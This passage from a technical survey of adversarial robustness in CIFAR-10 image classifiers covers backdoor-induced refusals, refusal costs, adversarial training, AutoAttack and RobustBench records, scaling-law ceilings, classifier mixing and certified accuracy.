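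An attacker with access to the training data can plant a backdoor that later causes refusals. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that return a label only when a certifier proves it robust, and otherwise pass the input to a fallback such as a human operator. Their backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker can add to any image. The trigger stops the certifier from proving the label robust, rather than changing the label as an ordinary backdoor would, so the system refuses even when the label is right.

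The owner sees nothing wrong when testing the network, because the test images do not contain the trigger. Adding 1% poisoned examples to the training data lowered the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted existing defences against backdoors and found that they had little or no effect.

The attack prevents certifiers from proving robustness, but the certificates they do issue remain valid. The experiments tested certifiers that compute bounds layer by layer, not randomised smoothing. Smoothing has the same weakness in principle, because a trigger that divides the votes would make it abstain. An owner who certifies a network only once, on test images, faces a different danger, because the certified accuracy measured then does not apply to images that carry the trigger.

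### Putting a price on refusal

Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to an error. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a refusal c and a right answer nothing. Then

average loss = share wrong + c × share refused.

Only wrong answers add to the loss when c = 0, but when c = 1 a refusal is as bad as an error, and the loss is one minus accuracy on all inputs. If the network is right about an image with probability p, answering adds 1 − p to the loss on average and refusing adds c, so the network should answer when p exceeds 1 − c. The coin-toss rule of Kashani Motlagh and colleagues therefore suits a c of about one half. Geifman and El-Yaniv's strict threshold would be worthwhile only if c were below about 0.27.

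The same calculation can rank the defences that Mitros and colleagues compared. On attacked images, if their accuracies cover only answered inputs, the smoothed plain network was wrong on 27.0% and refused 27.75%. MMLDA was wrong on 54.3% and never refused. Smoothing has the lower loss when

0.270 + 0.2775c < 0.543, that is, when c is below about 0.98.

Smoothing therefore does better for almost any value of c, although it does not label more attacked images correctly. With SWAG, it does better only if c is below about 0.10.

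On clean images, however, MMLDA does better, even if refusals add nothing to the loss. It was wrong on 4.8% of them, while the smoothed plain network was wrong on 12.0% and refused 13.0%. The better choice therefore depends on how many images an attacker has altered. If c is 0.5, smoothing has the lower loss only when more than half of all images are under attack. If refusals add nothing to the loss, the break-even point is about 21%. These comparisons take the published results at face value, although the attack was probably too weak.

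Addepalli and colleagues used stronger attacks, and their results allow a cleaner comparison, between the same network with and without refusals. Suppose the attacker causes an error wherever possible and a refusal otherwise. If an error counts as 1 and a refusal as c, the loss for feature smoothing is 0.337 + 0.232c with refusals and 0.490 without, so refusing lowers the loss if c is below about 0.66. For the three other networks, the limit is between 0.64 and 0.66. On clean images, the limit is lower, about 0.5 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.6 for feature smoothing, if the threshold is set to refuse the full 10% allowed.

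A fixed c is reasonable only while the fallback can keep up with the refusals. Lorenz and colleagues contrast a spam filter, which can set a doubtful message aside, with obstacle detection in a self-driving car. Addepalli and colleagues point out that the driver of such a car may not be able to take over in time. A human reviewer may handle a few refusals an hour with little effort, but an attacker who forces a refusal on every image creates a queue, and c then rises with each further refusal.

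## Benchmark results: how much accuracy defences recover today

The top CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels 93.68% of clean test images and 73.71% under a standard attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It never abstains, so both figures are accuracies on all inputs. Like the other leading networks, it gets its robustness from adversarial training.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

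Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst image within the budget around each of them:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled images (x, y). Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with PGD:

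1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, then take PGD steps that raise the current network's loss.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Discard the perturbed images and attack the updated network on the next batch.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the image that attains the maximum. PGD only comes close to that maximum, so the theorem applies only approximately here.

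For a two-class linear classifier, the worst-case attack can be calculated exactly. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the attack lowers the score of the correct class by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so putting more weight on a pixel helps only if that pixel's average evidence for the class exceeds ε. In the invented distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature averages 0.054 in the direction of the label, and the attacker can shift it by 0.108. Adversarial training therefore drives the weights on those features towards zero and keeps the strong feature.

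Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It became the reference defence because its results have held up under stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD in 2017, and RobustBench gives 44.04% for their network under a much stronger attack. By contrast, when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences in 2020, accuracy for most of them fell to the level of a network without the defence.

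### AutoAttack

RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020. It combines four attacks:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts automatically.
- The same attack on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- A targeted version of Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
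- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs.

The second loss is

−(z_y − largest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. The very large scores that probably stalled the early attacks on MMLDA therefore don't make its gradient vanish.

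Each attack runs only on the images still classified correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. If two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly labelled, but only 45% are correctly labelled under both, the measured accuracy is 45%. Combining attacks that use different losses, or no gradients, makes it less likely that a single weakness in the method inflates the result.

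AutoAttack is a fixed attack, so RobustBench has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Three entries that each add a new component to an already adversarially trained network show why this column is needed.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
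| MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations of a network's features around their averages. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to improve the accuracy of both networks, but PGD adapted with BPDA brought accuracy below that of the original networks. The neural ODE block, which processes features through a differential equation, also appeared to improve accuracy, but the gain disappeared against perturbations computed on the original network.

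### Which defences RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues accept only defences that AutoAttack can test reliably. A network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often just make gradient attacks harder. They say they will relax the rules when a reliable standard test exists.

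The second rule excludes randomised smoothing and most diffusion purification. If the label for an image can change from one run to the next, robust accuracy needs a different definition, and standard attacks may be too weak even when they average over the randomness. The leaderboard also ranks networks by upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas randomised smoothing is mainly useful for providing a lower bound.

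MMLDA would meet the rules but has no entry. The paper that introduced its successor, the MMC loss, has an entry with 80.89% clean accuracy and 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The entry must be for one of the paper's adversarially trained networks, since the MMC loss alone kept less than 0.5% accuracy. Pang and colleagues had reported about 54% to 55% for such networks under 50-step PGD, so that test overstated their robustness by more than ten points.

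Two other defences that try to separate the classes in feature space provide practically no robustness. RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 0.28% for *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and 0.00% for *ClusTR* (2020).

### The record from 2018 to 2024

The table shows the highest accuracy on RobustBench by year of publication, measured under the strongest known attack on each network. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

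| Year | Network | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
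| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

No network from 2022 beat the 2021 record. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first in April 2026. When Bunzel compiled his comparison that July, he found no entry newer than 2024. The record may therefore have stood for two years partly because few people submitted new networks.

Entries that differ in only one or two respects help to separate the causes of the 30-point rise:

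- **More real images.** A 2020 paper trained WideResNet-70-16 with and without additional real images. They raised accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 65.87%, and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.
- **Better synthetic images.** With 100 million synthetic images from 2021, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38%. With only 20 million from a better generator, it reached 67.31% in 2023, although other training details may also have changed.
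- **Larger networks.** On the same 100 million images from 2021, accuracy was 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.
- **Better training methods.** With no added images, WideResNet-34-10 went from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% with TRADES in 2019 and 58.04% in 2022.

Training has also become far longer. The 2024 network processed 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set. One in eight was a CIFAR-10 image and the rest were synthetic, so the network saw each original about 1,250 times.

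Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, as would be expected if a shortage of data was limiting both. This is evidence against a strict trade-off between the two at the levels reached so far.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy. They fitted a formula for the test loss of an adversarially trained network with N parameters and D training images:

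L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the network trains on more images. E is what remains with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

Eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, were trained on up to 100 million images from each of several generators. A formula for the loss, with constants fitted to some of the runs, also predicted the loss on two sets of images left out of the fit. With high-quality images, the best use of ten times more computation is a network about three times larger, trained on about three times as many images.

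The formula implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record. This is good evidence that the formula works near the range of the experiments.

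With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy is predicted to reach about 90%. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or an estimated 3,000 years or so on 25,000 modern GPUs. The record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

The 90% figure is much less certain than the near-term predictions. It relies on extrapolating by a factor of almost a billion, and two versions of the formula give E as 0.48 and 0.52. The constants also describe only one family of networks and one training method. Better methods raised the accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 by 14 points without any added images, and a future improvement of that kind could lower E. The forecast is strong evidence against relying on scale alone, but much weaker evidence that every method faces a limit.

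### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, to find out whether the ceiling came from their formula or from the task. The network had misclassified 632 of these before the attack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the clean versions.

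People were on average about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If they had got all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling in the formula. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

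The result casts doubt on the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 does not change an image's true label. This assumption is more plausible for undefended networks, because the perturbations that fool them usually look like faint noise. A robust network is harder to fool, so the attacker may have to add parts of another object to the image.

The size of the effect is uncertain because all three people belonged to the research team and one network produced all the images. The researchers also searched for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise its accuracy. A fair correction would also remove invalid images that the network labelled correctly.

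The evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle recover the original label even when the attacked image looks like another class to a person. Whether it should do so depends on the purpose of the benchmark.

### What robustness costs on clean images

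Bunzel compared the 98 defended networks in the L∞ track with ordinary classifiers. On average, the defended networks label 87.49% of images correctly when the images are clean and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their average clean accuracy is 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. For the ten most robust networks, the gap is 5.9 points.

The leading robust network misclassifies 6.32% of clean images, more than twelve times as many as the best ordinary classifier. This comparison suits someone choosing a classifier, who could pick the best ordinary one. To isolate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, the robust and ordinary networks should have the same architecture. Bunzel found an exact match for 41 robust networks, with an average gap of 7.9 points, but had to substitute a related architecture for another 55.

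Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, but the loss has shrunk as training improved. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is about 96.0% accurate on these images, and one adversarially trained on 20 million synthetic images reaches 92.44%, a gap of 3.6 points. This gap probably understates the loss, because the ordinary network was not trained on synthetic images.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

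Another way to reduce the cost is to combine two networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier and a robust one:

p_mix = (1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_robust, with α at least ½

The average helps because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues widen this gap by transforming the robust network's scores with a function that has only three parameters. They also replace the ordinary network's probabilities with 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the others, so that an attacker gains nothing by making that network more confident.

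Suppose α = 0.75 and the input is a clean picture of a cat. The ordinary network predicts "cat", while the robust one gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.35. The mixture gives "cat" 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51 and "dog" 0.34, so the ordinary network corrects the robust one's mistake. If an attack makes the ordinary network predict "dog", but the robust one still gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the mixture gives "cat" 0.53 and "dog" 0.40, which is still correct.

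The ordinary network cannot change the robust network's answer if the robust network's top two probabilities differ by more than (1 − α)/α, which is one third here. A larger α protects more of the robust network's answers but means the ordinary network corrects fewer mistakes.

On RobustBench, the mixture has 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under an attack that the mixture's designers adapted to it. The two best single networks trained with 50 million synthetic images have about 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% to 71.1% under attack. The mixture is about two points more accurate on clean images and a little over one point less accurate under attack. On these figures, it labels more images correctly overall unless an attacker has altered more than about three fifths of them.

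### A higher claim under a different test

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial noise of up to 8/255, three percentage points above the leaderboard record, without adversarial training. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, builds a network from small rotating units that pull their neighbours towards a consistent state. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then is trained on labels.

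The oscillating network and the predictive training seem to work together. Without predictive training, the oscillating network reached 64.98%, while an ordinary residual network with predictive training had almost no robustness. The results are also very sensitive to the design. Moving from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced accuracy under attack.

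The units start from random states, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, and averaged gradients over 20 draws. They note that leaderboard results are not directly comparable. In their comparison, DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, scores 71.29% under this type of test, but Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% by majority vote after correcting the gradients. The test's failure may be specific to purification, but it shows how much such a test can overstate robustness.

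Habibi and colleagues also ran gradient-free attacks, transfer attacks and longer PGD attacks, which are sensible checks for gradient masking. But no outside group has confirmed the 76.63% figure with its own attack yet. Their deterministic variant would be easier to test independently, because it gives an attacker fixed gradients. The paper cites the 2024 scaling study as a reason to look for new architectures, but doesn't test that study's ceiling.

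### Why certified accuracy needs its own column

The following figures all describe CIFAR-10 classifiers under a limited attack, but they measure different things.

| Defence | Budget | Evidence | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2024 record | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | None | 73.71% |
| Oscillatory predictive learning | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack-rand | None | 76.63% |
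| Five-layer network trained for verification | L∞, 8/255 | Proof | None | 32.24% |
| Certified detector | L∞, 8/255 | Proof | Acceptable on perturbed images | 37% |
| Randomised smoothing, trained with attacks | L2, 1.75 | Proof | Count as not correct | 24% |
| The same, with more data | L2, 0.5 | Proof | Count as not correct | 63% |

The first two figures are upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower, and the last four are lower bounds that a better proof could raise. The two bounds are close for the five-layer network. Its proven accuracy is 32.24%, and RobustBench reports 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The 2024 record network has only an upper bound, 73.71%.

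When comparing defences, the perturbation budget matters as much as the type of evidence. Smoothing's 63% and the record of 73.71% are not directly comparable because they concern different norms. At the same L2 budget as smoothing, 0.5, the 20 networks that Bunzel lists average 76.36% under AutoAttack. The best reaches 87.28%, though this figure may be too high because the network uses MeanSparse. The diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues has a certified accuracy above 70% at that budget, which is up to 17 points below the best AutoAttack result.

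The certified detector can refuse a perturbed image without losing credit, while smoothing gets no credit for abstaining, so the detector's 37% against smoothing's 24% does not show that it labels more images correctly. Mitros and colleagues' results for MMLDA and smoothing don't belong in this table because their pixel scale is unknown and their attack was probably too weak.

### Attacks outside the benchmark

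A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value has no particular protection against a large change to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests leaderboard networks against attacks of this kind, changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels for the robust CIFAR-10 networks. Across all the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, its new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an earlier one failed, and the reverse happened in 263. Testing with either attack alone would therefore overstate robustness to such changes.

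Talluri reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten leaderboard networks, which suggests that accuracy drops considerably when the attacker can use more than one norm. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because his reference table lists one WideResNet-28-10 at 64.58% robust accuracy, while RobustBench lists it at 60.73%.

Researchers have tested on the same 10,000 images with the same attack for years, which also encourages them to choose methods that happen to suit both. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks to reduce this risk, but testing new attacks on the same images doesn't measure how much of a gain would carry over to new images. Small differences in rank mean little, since the networks at 71.07% and 70.69% differ by 38 correctly classified images.
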